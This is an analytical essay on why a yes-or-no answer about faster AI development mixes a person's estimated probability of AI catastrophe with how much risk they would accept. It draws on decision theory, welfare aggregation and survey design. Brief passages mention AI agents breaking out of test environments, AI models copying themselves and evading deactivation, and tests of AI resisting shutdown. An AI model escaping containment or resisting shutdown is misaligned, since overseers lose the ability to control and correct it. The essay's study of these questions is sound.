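# Separating beliefs about AI catastrophe from willingness to accept the risk

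## Two reasons for accepting faster AI development

Debates over how fast to develop artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on how likely the technology is to end in disaster. A person's *catastrophe probability* is the chance they assign to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. People in the field call it p(doom), but they use the term loosely. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates Axios collected also vary widely. Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Elon Musk has said around 20%, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, 10% to 25%, and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%.

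Musk and Amodei both run companies that build AI. A much wider audience noticed this in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) summed up the reaction as a question: why race toward a technology that its own builders believe could destroy us?

Two people can want faster AI development for different reasons. One thinks catastrophe is so unlikely that it hardly affects the decision. The other thinks it is a real danger but would accept the risk for the sake of longer lives or greater wealth. If a pollster asks whether AI development should speed up, both say yes. A raw answer like this, which accepts AI development or its pace, is called *stated tolerance*, and it combines what a person believes with what they want.

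### The acceptance rule

A little decision theory pulls the two apart. Give the status quo, a world without the AI development in question, the value zero. Let B be the gain if development goes well, L the loss if it ends in catastrophe, and p the person's catastrophe probability. Development then brings B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p. A person who goes by expected value accepts it if

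(1 − p)B ≥ pL.

Moving pB to the right-hand side gives B ≥ p(B + L), and so

p ≤ B/(B + L) = p*.

p* is the *tolerance threshold*, the highest catastrophe probability at which the person would still accept AI development for its benefits. It depends only on the *trade-off rate* L/B, since B/(B + L) equals 1/(1 + L/B). The trade-off rate is how bad a person finds the catastrophe relative to how good they find the benefits. A rate of 99 gives a threshold of 1%, and a rate of 9 gives a threshold of 10%.

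Three invented people show how the rule works.

| | Catastrophe probability | Threshold p* | Trade-off rate L/B | Answer now | Answer if all believed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 3% | about 32 | accepts | refuses |
| Ben | 15% | 25% | 3 | accepts | accepts |
| Carl | 10% | 8% | 11.5 | refuses | accepts |

Ann and Ben accept and Carl refuses. Carl would run more than twice the risk that Ann would, but he refuses because he thinks the danger is ten times as large as she does. Anyone who saw only their answers would mistake him for the cautious one. Suppose new evidence then convinces all three that the probability is 5%. Ann now refuses, Carl accepts, and Ben still accepts. A poll would show no change, with two out of three accepting both before and after, even though Ann and Carl had switched sides.

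The rule compares development with no development. For decisions about speed, the relevant quantity is the *added risk from speed*, which is the probability of catastrophe under faster development minus the probability under slower development. An AI company founder who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% may see no added risk in hurrying if they expect rivals to build the same system anyway. That founder can favour speed without being willing to accept much risk for it.

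### What the threshold contains

p* depends partly on a belief about the world, the size of the benefits a person expects from AI, so it is only roughly right to call p the belief and p* the preference. AI that goes well might end most disease, or it might do little more than make offices cheaper to run. p* also depends on how much the person values those benefits, how bad they consider the catastrophe (L), and their attitude to risk. L is larger for somebody who counts all future generations than for somebody who counts only the people now alive. Attitude to risk matters because many people value a second doubling of income less than the first and will not stake their lives on it.

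The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out thresholds of this kind while taking no view on the actual risk. He imagines a planner who weighs everyone's welfare. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth jumps to 10%, but adopting it carries a one-time chance δ that everybody dies at once. Jones gives death the value zero. The planner therefore adopts AI as long as (1 − δ)U(AI) is greater than U(no AI), where U stands for total welfare with future years discounted, and the cutoff is

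δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI).

This is p* in different notation. L is U(no AI), all the welfare that extinction would wipe out, and B is the improvement U(AI) − U(no AI). The actual risk δ does not appear on the right-hand side.

Risk aversion enters through γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With γ = 2 and a year of life valued at six times a year's consumption, as Jones values it for the United States, his formula gives 325 units of welfare without AI and about 342 with it. The planner could gain 17 units or lose 325, so the cutoff is 4.9%. Welfare in this case cannot exceed 350 units however rich people become, so even a "singularity" that delivered infinite consumption overnight would raise the cutoff only to 7.1%.

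| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and death rate halved | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the first column of cutoffs, raising γ from 1.01 to 3 shrinks the tolerable risk by a factor of eighteen. Economists regard all of these γ values as worth considering, though Jones finds the near-100% cutoffs at the low end of that range unappealing. In the row for γ = 2, the cutoff rises about sixfold if AI also halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, because extra years of life do not lose their value in the way extra consumption does. The planner's preferences are the same in both cases, so two people with the same values could have thresholds of 5% and 29% if they expect different benefits from AI.

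Caring more about the distant future can make a person more or less cautious, depending on how AI affects mortality. In Jones's singularity case with γ = 2, discounting the future less lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change mortality. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%, because a great many future people would live longer.

Jones uses these numbers to explore what drives the answer. His planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones grants that many people consider extinction worse than that, which would lower their thresholds. He also points out that people on low incomes have more to gain from growth and should be more willing than the rich to accept the risk.

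A simpler model in the same paper does need a figure for the risk, and its results depend heavily on that figure. With γ = 1 and an extinction risk of 1% for each year of use, the planner should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. At 2% a year, the planner should never switch it on. Jones says he made both rates up. The planner has the same values in both cases, so the decision changes only because the estimated risk does.

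### Low estimates and high thresholds in practice

LeCun is the clearest case of a low estimate. He told Emily Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blames the year's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, on leaky design and poor oversight, and thinks they were preventable. In October 2026 he argued in Seoul against slowing AI development. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports his reasons: present systems are not clever enough to control people, progress comes gradually, and with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. All of these points bear on p rather than on how much risk the benefits would justify, so LeCun's threshold could be 2% or 40% without any change in what he says about pace.

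Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, bases his case for acceleration on the interests of people now alive. He thinks AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would almost certainly be powerful enough to transform medicine, so with every year of delay, more people die whom that medicine would have saved. In his example, a ten-year pause would halve the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die in each of those years, or some 680 million in all, which is 8.3% of everyone alive. The pause would therefore spare the average living person a 1% chance of death from AI but leave them with an 8.3% chance of death from causes that AI might have cured.

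The calculation favours acceleration by assuming that AI could prevent all of those deaths from the first year on. It also leaves out future generations. Barnett defends this omission partly by arguing that AI systems that replaced humanity might carry on a civilisation of comparable moral worth, which would make L smaller. His critics reject this argument, replying that such systems would probably not care about what humans care about and may have no experiences at all.

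Barnett's argument also depends on beliefs. By his own arithmetic, a pause is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points per year of delay. Someone who expects a pause to exceed that threshold can share all his values and still reject his conclusion. He also accepts that delay would be rational for someone who thought extinction highly probable. He has put the chance that AI kills him within twenty years at roughly 4%, which is far above LeCun's figure but far below the level at which his threshold would justify a pause.

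The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes the same argument with more extreme numbers in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance of universal death was below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If successful AI gave people only 20 extra years, the cutoff would be 33%. Bostrom also stresses that the status quo is not safe, since 170,000 people die every day. The acceptance rule sets the value of the status quo at zero only as a reference point. A risk below the cutoff also doesn't mean that launching at once is best. When Bostrom includes safety research that lowers the risk over time, waiting is often better in his models, typically for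 less than ten years.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom interprets Bostrom as still thinking that extinction is substantially likely but that the gains are larger. On that reading, Bostrom is a purer example than Barnett of someone who accepts faster development despite the risk. Haggstrom objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, whom he cares about, and that most people care about much more than their own well-being. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life, would not name even 1% and would think the question mad. He may well be right, but he is guessing how people would answer.

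AI experts who want faster development do seem to give lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Those who wanted AGI soon leaned toward agreeing that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8. None of the survey's nine statements covered how much risk the benefits would justify, so the two groups may differ on that too.

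### Concern ratings and the reach of evidence

Questions about worry have the same problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, some of whom were asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Of those asked, 86% said the spread of false information deserves "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. A researcher might rate the first highly because it seems almost certain, and the second because it would be terrible even if it were rare. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario might strike people as "especially disastrous, or especially likely, or both", and their results don't show which.

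The difference determines what could change anyone's mind. Ann and Carl disagree about how dangerous AI is, which evidence can in principle settle. Such evidence could include tests of whether AI systems resist being switched off, or the record of which forecasts came true. Ben and somebody who shares his estimate of 15% and his hopes for AI, but has a threshold of 5%, can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to accept faster AI development, because no experiment can establish how large a chance of extinction is worth taking to spare people now alive from disease and old age.

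Evidence about the benefits of AI can change the threshold, because the threshold depends partly on beliefs about those benefits. In Jones's figures for γ = 2, the threshold is a 29.0% probability of catastrophe if AI will halve the death rate, and 4.9% if it will only make people richer. A person who puts the probability at 15% should therefore accept AI in the first case and refuse it in the second. A run of failed drug trials could turn that person against faster AI without changing their values or their estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

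## Why a choice alone cannot reveal both belief and preference

Dividing both sides of the acceptance rule, (1 − p)B ≥ pL, by (1 − p)L gives

B/L ≥ p/(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds of catastrophe as the person sees them. The left-hand side is the odds at their threshold, because p* = B/(B + L) means that p*/(1 − p*) = B/L. Taking natural logarithms turns the comparison into a subtraction, and the person accepts if

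log-odds(p*) − log-odds(p) ≥ 0,

where the *log-odds* of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 1% has −4.6.

This difference is the person's margin for acceptance. Ann, with an estimate of 1% and a threshold of 3%, has a margin of 1.12. Ben, at 15% and 25%, has 0.64, and Carl, at 10% and 8%, has −0.25. Ann has the widest margin even though she would tolerate the least risk. A yes or no shows only whether the margin is positive or negative. Even the exact margin would not reveal the estimate or the threshold, because adding the same amount to both log-odds leaves the difference unchanged. Someone with an estimate of 1% and a threshold of 1.9% would have about the same margin as Ben.

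Polling more people does not help, because the problem is one of *identification*. A quantity is identified if the kind of data collected could single out one value for it, given unlimited respondents. A yes-or-no poll of everyone alive would identify the share of people with a positive margin, but not their catastrophe probabilities or their thresholds.

### Two respondents with the same answers

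Two more invented people make the problem sharper, because they agree on more than a single yes.

| | Respondent 1 | Respondent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability p | 1% | 10% |
| Gain B | 20 | 22 |
| Loss L | 1,000 | 100 |
| Expected value | 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.8 | 0.90 × 22 − 0.10 × 100 = 9.8 |
| Threshold p* | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| Log-odds margin | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Expected value if p were 10% | −82 | 9.8 |

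Both respondents value the project at 9.8 and accept it, though respondent 2 would tolerate nine times as much risk. Changing the benefits does not distinguish them. With half the gain and the same catastrophe, both would value the project at −0.1 and refuse. A researcher who offered smaller and smaller benefits would see both switch to refusal at the same point, just above half the original gain. This would measure the margin exactly but would not reveal the belief and the preference that produce it.

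The two respondents have the same expected value because it depends only on each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility, and these products are the same for both respondents. Respondent 2 thinks success is slightly less likely than respondent 1 does (90% instead of 99%) but values it 1.1 times as much (0.99/0.90). Respondent 2 also thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely but a tenth as bad.

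The trick works for any belief. *Subjective expected utility* is the theory that people weight the utility of each outcome by their own probability for the state of the world that produces it, then choose the option with the highest total. Suppose that the utility of an outcome may depend on the state in which it occurs. If a person gives a state probability π and an outcome there utility u, an analyst can substitute any other probability π′ above zero, as long as the utility becomes

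u′ = (π/π′) × u.

Then π′u′ = πu in every state, so every option keeps the same expected utility. Tsakas (2021) gives the two-state version of this formula in *Identification of misreported beliefs* and explains that even a complete record of a person's preferences among all possible options would fit every belief, each with its own utility function.

Different beliefs and preferences can also lead to the same choice in ordinary experiments, where utility is not unusual. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (one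 selfish, one that also values the other player's payoff) with three beliefs about how likely each offer is to be accepted. Four of the six offer half, including two selfish proposers who do so because they think a smaller offer is too likely to be refused.

The last row of the table does separate the two respondents. If both assume a catastrophe probability of 10%, respondent 1's value for the project falls to −82 while respondent 2's stays at 9.8. A survey can ask about this case by telling people what probability to assume, provided that they set aside their own estimates when they answer.

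### Why extinction is a hard case

For many everyday events, we can reasonably assume that an outcome is worth the same whether or not the event happens. Someone who would rather receive $100 if it rains tomorrow than if it stays dry probably thinks rain is more likely, since the money buys the same things in either weather. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of subjective expected utility relies on this assumption to derive a single set of beliefs from a person's choices.

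The assumption fails completely with extinction, because a hundred dollars is worth nothing to a dead person and nobody is left to pay out the bet. Savage's approach also compares the same outcome across states, but a long and prosperous life is impossible in the state where AI has killed everyone.

Tsakas derives a formula that shows how far a bet can mislead. When a person bets on an event, the odds that their choices reveal are

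true odds × (worth of the prize if the event happens ÷ worth of the prize if it doesn't).

Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 9. If the prize would be worth half as much to them after a catastrophe, their bets would imply a probability of about 5%. If the catastrophe left survivors desperate for money and doubled the prize's worth, their bets would imply 18%. As the prize's worth approaches zero, so does the implied probability, whatever the person believes. Extinction would make the prize worthless, so a bet on it could not reveal the difference between LeCun's beliefs and Yampolskiy's.

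One can settle a bet on AI catastrophe by paying the pessimist in advance and having them pay back more if humanity survives to an agreed date. But the terms a pessimist accepts also depend on how much they prefer money now to money later, so those terms still reflect both belief and preference.

*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler 1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) shows how a person's other interests in an event distort such bets. When the value of an extra dollar depends on how rich a person already is, choices between lotteries reveal the person's true probability if they have no other stake in whether the event happens. An outside expert might meet this condition when judging whether a new drug will pass its trial, but everyone has a stake in whether humanity goes extinct.

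### Extra assumptions and extra data

There are two ways out in theory. The analyst can assume more about people or collect something besides their choices among options.

Savage, for example, adds the assumption that utility does not depend on the state, but choices alone cannot fully test it. Tsakas points out that a person's choices can fit a utility function that is the same in every state even if their real utilities differ between states and their real beliefs differ from those inferred from their choices.

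Economists also often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the objective probabilities, which leaves only their preferences to work out. Manski finds the assumption implausible even for school-leavers deciding whether to go to college, because labour economists with far more data still disagree about how much college adds to earnings. If students do not consider their own ability when predicting their earnings, an economist who assumes that they do may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings.

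The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If an analyst assumed that both respondents put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, their acceptance would imply that both had thresholds of at least 5%. Respondent 1's threshold is actually 2%, so the inferred threshold would be at least two and a half times the true value. The analyst also has no agreed objective probability to use, because prominent estimates range from close to zero to 99.99%.

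Jacques Drèze's 1987 theory solves this with extra data. It lets people influence which state occurs, so their efforts reveal how much they care about it. A version for AI could ask what people would give up for a safety measure that cuts the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point. The measure is worth 0.005 × (B + L) to a person, whatever their estimate of p. That is 5.1 for respondent 1, or 52% of what the project is worth to them, and 0.61 for respondent 2, or 6%. The question has to state the cut in percentage points, and respondents have to believe it. A measure that "halves the risk" would be worth 52% of the project's value to respondent 1 and 62% to respondent 2, so their answers would barely distinguish them.

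In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed adding hypothetical choices in which the analyst sets the probabilities, such as asking both respondents to assume 10%. Karni's 1999 method instead uses real payments and makes them larger and larger, assuming that the utility money can bring is limited in every state. Tsakas objects that this would be ruinously expensive or else hypothetical after all. The method would not work for extinction, however large the payments.

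Tsakas's own method uses a second choice to find only whether a person's bet overstated or understated their belief, not by how much. After betting on an event, the person chooses between two coin tosses involving the prize and some action that makes the event more likely, such as a donation to a candidate's campaign. One toss delivers both the prize and the action or neither, and the other delivers exactly one of them. This could be useful for elections, but in the case of extinction the direction of the error is already obvious.

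Manski's remedy, the simplest, is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the answers with data on their choices. If respondents 1 and 2 truthfully report 1% and 10%, the researcher knows that their thresholds are at least 1% and 10%, respectively. Knowing the size of each margin as well would give the exact thresholds.

### Whether stated beliefs are only talk

Many economists would reject Manski's remedy because their profession has long accepted people's actions as evidence, but not their statements. Their doubt is reasonable, since people lose nothing by answering a survey inaccurately and may use their answers to express an attitude. American Democrats and Republicans, for example, report very different probabilities that a given candidate will win. They may believe these figures, or, as Tsakas notes, they may be exaggerating in favour of their own side. Someone who dislikes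 AI companies could similarly exaggerate the probability of extinction by answering 50%.

People also misjudge or misreport what they would do. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses a large American survey that in 2016 asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working two years later if their health was good and if it was poor. Their answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their actual work status in 2018 implied a smaller effect.

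However, Manski found very little scientific basis for economists' hostility to stated expectations. It went back largely to a 1946 critique of interviews with businessmen and to studies in the 1950s and early 1960s in which households' vague verbal predictions about their finances poorly predicted what they bought. In 1966 the economist F. Thomas Juster suggested that a consumer who says "yes, I intend to buy a car" means only that the probability is high enough to make yes a better answer than no. He instead asked consumers for the probability, on a scale from "no chance" to "certain" with a number beside each phrase, and found that it predicted purchases better than yes-or-no answers did.

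Manski reports that people in later surveys were as willing to answer questions about probabilities as ordinary attitude questions, which eased concerns that they would refuse or say only 0, 50 or 100%. They used the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5%, or to the nearest 1% close to 0 and 100%. This is good evidence for using such questions about purchases, jobs and income, which people know something about and researchers can check later. It is much weaker support for estimates of extinction, which nobody has experienced and no researcher could check afterwards.

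Inaccurate statements can still be informative. Méango and colleagues use people's answers to distinguish between them, without assuming that the answers predict behaviour. In their example, one job-seeker reports a 90% chance of taking a job whatever the wage, while another reports 90% at a high wage and 10% at a low one. Both may be overstating their willingness to work, but the second cares more about pay. The method concerns stated choices rather than beliefs, so the reasoning applies to catastrophe estimates only if people who report higher probabilities tend to believe catastrophe is more likely, even when the reported figures overstate or understate their beliefs.

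In a deeper version of the objection, a subjective probability is only a number that an analyst infers from choices, so stated beliefs must measure something else. Manski cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman against this view. They observed that a person bets on a team because they think it will win, and does not discover this belief by examining their own bets. If they are right, respondents 1 and 2 differ even though no bet could show it.

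Rejecting stated beliefs does not make polls about AI more reliable, because a person who tells a pollster that AI should speed up is also only making a statement. An analyst who discards stated probabilities but keeps stated tolerance for risk is left with an answer that mixes belief and preference, without the one that might separate them.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

The difference between belief and preference matters even when everyone gives the same answer. Welfare economics relies heavily on the *Pareto principle*, which holds that if every member of society prefers one option to another, society should too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Philippe Mongin (2015) argues that the principle should not apply to *spurious unanimity*, where people agree for conflicting reasons.

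Mongin's example is a proposed bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. One group in the poor country expects the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will end, and they welcome that. The rest expect only a little traffic, which will make life easier while preserving the traditions they love. Everyone wants the bridge, but each group would be dismayed if the other turned out to be right. Mongin concludes that an international organisation with money for the bridge should not treat this agreement as a reason to build it, though he doesn't treat it as a reason to refuse either.

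Respondents 1 and 2 are a milder case, because both consider catastrophe the worse outcome. Yet each accepts the project for a reason the other would reject. Respondent 1 thinks catastrophe would be dreadful but very unlikely, while Respondent 2 thinks it is ten times as likely but only a tenth as bad.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, offer a way to reach a verdict. They too deny that society must always endorse a unanimous choice. Their example is a duel that both men want to fight because each is confident of winning. They would respect unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities, and they prove that society's probabilities and utilities must then both be weighted sums of those of its members. With equal weights, this means averaging the beliefs and adding the utilities. For the two respondents the average belief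 is 5.5%, the combined gain is 42 and the combined loss 1,100, so the project scores

0.945 × 42 − 0.055 × 1,100 = −20.8.

Society would reject a project that both its members accept, because averaging applies part of respondent 2's pessimism to respondent 1's much larger loss. That loss accounts for 55 of the 60.5 units of expected loss.

The combined threshold is 42/1,142, or 3.7%, so the result depends on how the observer combines the beliefs.

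| Belief used for the combined project | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Respondent 1's estimate (1%) | +30.6 |
| Average of the two log-odds (3.2%) | +5.0 |
| Plain average (5.5%) | −20.8 |
| Respondent 2's estimate (10%) | −72.2 |

Mongin has another objection to averaging. Suppose an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, put it back and keep its colour secret. An observer asks both whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Each says odd, which only someone who had drawn a white ball would say. The observer can infer that both drew white, so the total must be two, which is even, although any average of their probabilities would favour odd. If the two respondents' estimates rest on different evidence about AI, the right combined figure could likewise lie outside the range from 1% to 10%. *Bayesian social aggregation*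 (2024) makes a related objection to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's rule, which can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know.

An observer who had only the respondents' choices could not tell that their agreement was spurious. Respondent 2's choices fit a belief of 1%, a gain of 20 and a loss of 1,000 equally well. On that reading the two respondents are identical, so they agree for the same reasons, and the project scores +19.6. Mongin's analysis avoids this problem by setting aside utilities that depend on the state.

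Adding the utilities also assumes that a unit of respondent 1's utility counts the same as a unit of respondent 2's. Choices cannot establish this, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change what they choose. If respondent 1's units counted for less than about 0.42 of respondent 2's, the total at 5.5% would become positive.

Other economists would overrule unanimous choices less often. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) observe that beliefs can be mistaken but tastes cannot. They would respect a unanimous choice if some single belief, held by everyone, would justify it for each person. The duel fails this test, since no shared belief could make both men likely to win. The AI project passes, because both respondents would accept it if they shared respondent 1's estimate of 1%. *Utilitarian Aggregation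 with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes a stricter condition that counts only beliefs society can consider reasonable. Both respondents would accept the project only at a shared probability of about 2% or less, so a society that thought such figures unreasonably low would have grounds to disregard their agreement.

Some people would respect the unanimous choice anyway. An observer who rejects the project at 5.5% overrules both respondents based on an estimate that neither of them holds, and has to justify doing so. Mongin partly accepts this argument for politics. He separates the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they come from the people, and thinks spurious unanimity is a problem for democracy but not a reason to give it up. The case for respecting the choice is stronger if the two respondents have heard each other's reasons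 and still want to go ahead. Respondent 1 might change their mind, since they would reject the project if they were persuaded that the risk was above 2%.

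## Measuring how likely people think a catastrophe is

Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities, which helps only if their answers are close to what they believe. The question writer has to choose an event, a date by which it might happen, the circumstances to assume and an answer format. Each choice can change the answers, sometimes by a few percentage points and in one experiment by a factor of about 600,000.

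### Which catastrophe

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues worded the extinction question in three ways and showed each researcher only one. The first, general wording asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second narrowed the cause to humanity's inability to control advanced AI systems. The third added a 100-year limit to the general wording.

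| Wording | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Any catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is also caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more probable than a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general. Yet the question about losing control drew higher answers. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey, with about 150 answers to each wording, also produced medians of 5% for the general wording and 10% for the one about losing control. Perhaps naming a cause makes catastrophe easier to picture, and perhaps some people who saw the general wording never thought about losing control.

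Nearly all the researchers also answered a broader question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among the possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example of "extremely bad". The median for that category was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. One would expect higher answers, because the category also includes other disasters and the question assumes that powerful AI arrives. Having to divide 100% may hold the figure down, because respondents must leave some of it for the good outcomes.

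Two studies reused the general wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% from a self-selected audience at Harvard, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models the question. Neither study surveyed a new sample of AI researchers.

The acceptance rule requires p and L to describe the same event. A survey that asks for the probability of extinction and then for the acceptable risk of a "disaster" compares a belief about one event with a threshold for another.

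### By when, and assuming what

People should think a catastrophe more likely over a longer period, and the American public does. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that 9% of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The AI researchers' answers hardly depended on the period. Their mean was 14.4% with the 100-year limit and 16.2% without it, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. They may expect almost all the danger to fall within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

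Who counts as a sceptic can also depend on the time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to forecast rare and distant events, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Its research director describes the results in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The concerned group put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. FRI also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, which included AI halving the human population and badly damaging human wellbeing. The concerned group put the chance of these at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. In a survey about 2100, these sceptics would look the same as people who think catastrophe is unlikely at any date, although many of them seem to think it is distant. Someone who counts future generations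 in L needs an estimate for the longer horizon.

Answers even depend on whether the question asks for a probability or a date. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by given years, and asked others for the years by which the chance would reach given levels. The date with a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second's. The survey did not test both versions for extinction, but anyone estimating the risk by 2100 has to consider when powerful AI will arrive.

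Respondents also make different assumptions about the world unless the question tells them what to assume. FRI's two groups disagreed little about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2100. The sceptics thought it 90% likely and the concerned group 88%, so this explains little of their disagreement about the risk. If only powerful AI could cause extinction, assuming its arrival would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 0.11% and the concerned group's from 25% to about 28%. Other assumptions matter far more. The sceptics saw only about a 1% chance that by 2030 an independent tester would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. They said that if this happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

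### Words, percentages and odds

In the April 2023 poll, which offered verbal answers, an estimated 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". Two months later, Jamie Elsey and David Moss asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance of it happening by 2100 (*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, 2023). The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and about 13% of people said exactly zero. If opinions hadn't changed between the polls, at least 16% of the population must have considered a risk of 15% or more "not at all likely". The later poll covered a longer period, which probably explains part of the gap.

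Experienced officials can also sound reassuring about a risk while giving it a high probability. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI extinction and put the probability at about 15%.

The largest effect of question format comes from a public survey that FRI published in 2023 with the results of a forecasting tournament. Several hundred people gave AI a 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities, and asked for odds. The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

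FRI later repeated the exercise without the least likely examples, and several people chose the lowest number available. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be bad at judging small probabilities or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they only meant that the risk is very low, 2% and 1 in 30 million express the same belief. A researcher who took both figures literally would conclude that a person willing to accept a risk of up to 1% should refuse AI after giving the first answer and accept it after giving the second.

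The experiment both showed people examples and switched them from percentages to odds, so it can't tell which change had the effect. Testing low-probability examples with percentages and ordinary examples with odds would separate the two. It is also unclear how much experts' estimates would change. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee writing in a personal capacity expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom already had considered views. Another reader replied that a fall of even three or four orders of magnitude would transform the estimates. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, which offers some indirect reassurance. As of September 2024, FRI had not repeated the test with experts.

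*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may misread odds, taking 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. For risks below 1%, it suggests frequencies, and it advises against comparing figures with different denominators. "5 in 1,000" and "20 in 1,000" are easier to compare than "1 in 200" and "1 in 50". A clearer format doesn't help determine which estimate is right or whether the respondent thought about the question at all.

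### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Where an answer will become known, economists can pay for accuracy. Suppose a respondent reports a probability r and receives 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − r² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is 10% expects to earn

0.1 × [1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.9 × [1 − r²],

which is highest at r = 10%, so honesty pays best for anyone who simply wants the most money on average. As with a bet on extinction, nobody would be left to collect the first payment. Only 0.9 × (1 − r²) remains, and this is highest at r = 0. The respondent should therefore report zero whatever they believe. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, makes the same point about an employee who has to estimate the chance that their firm will go bankrupt and would receive no pay if it did.

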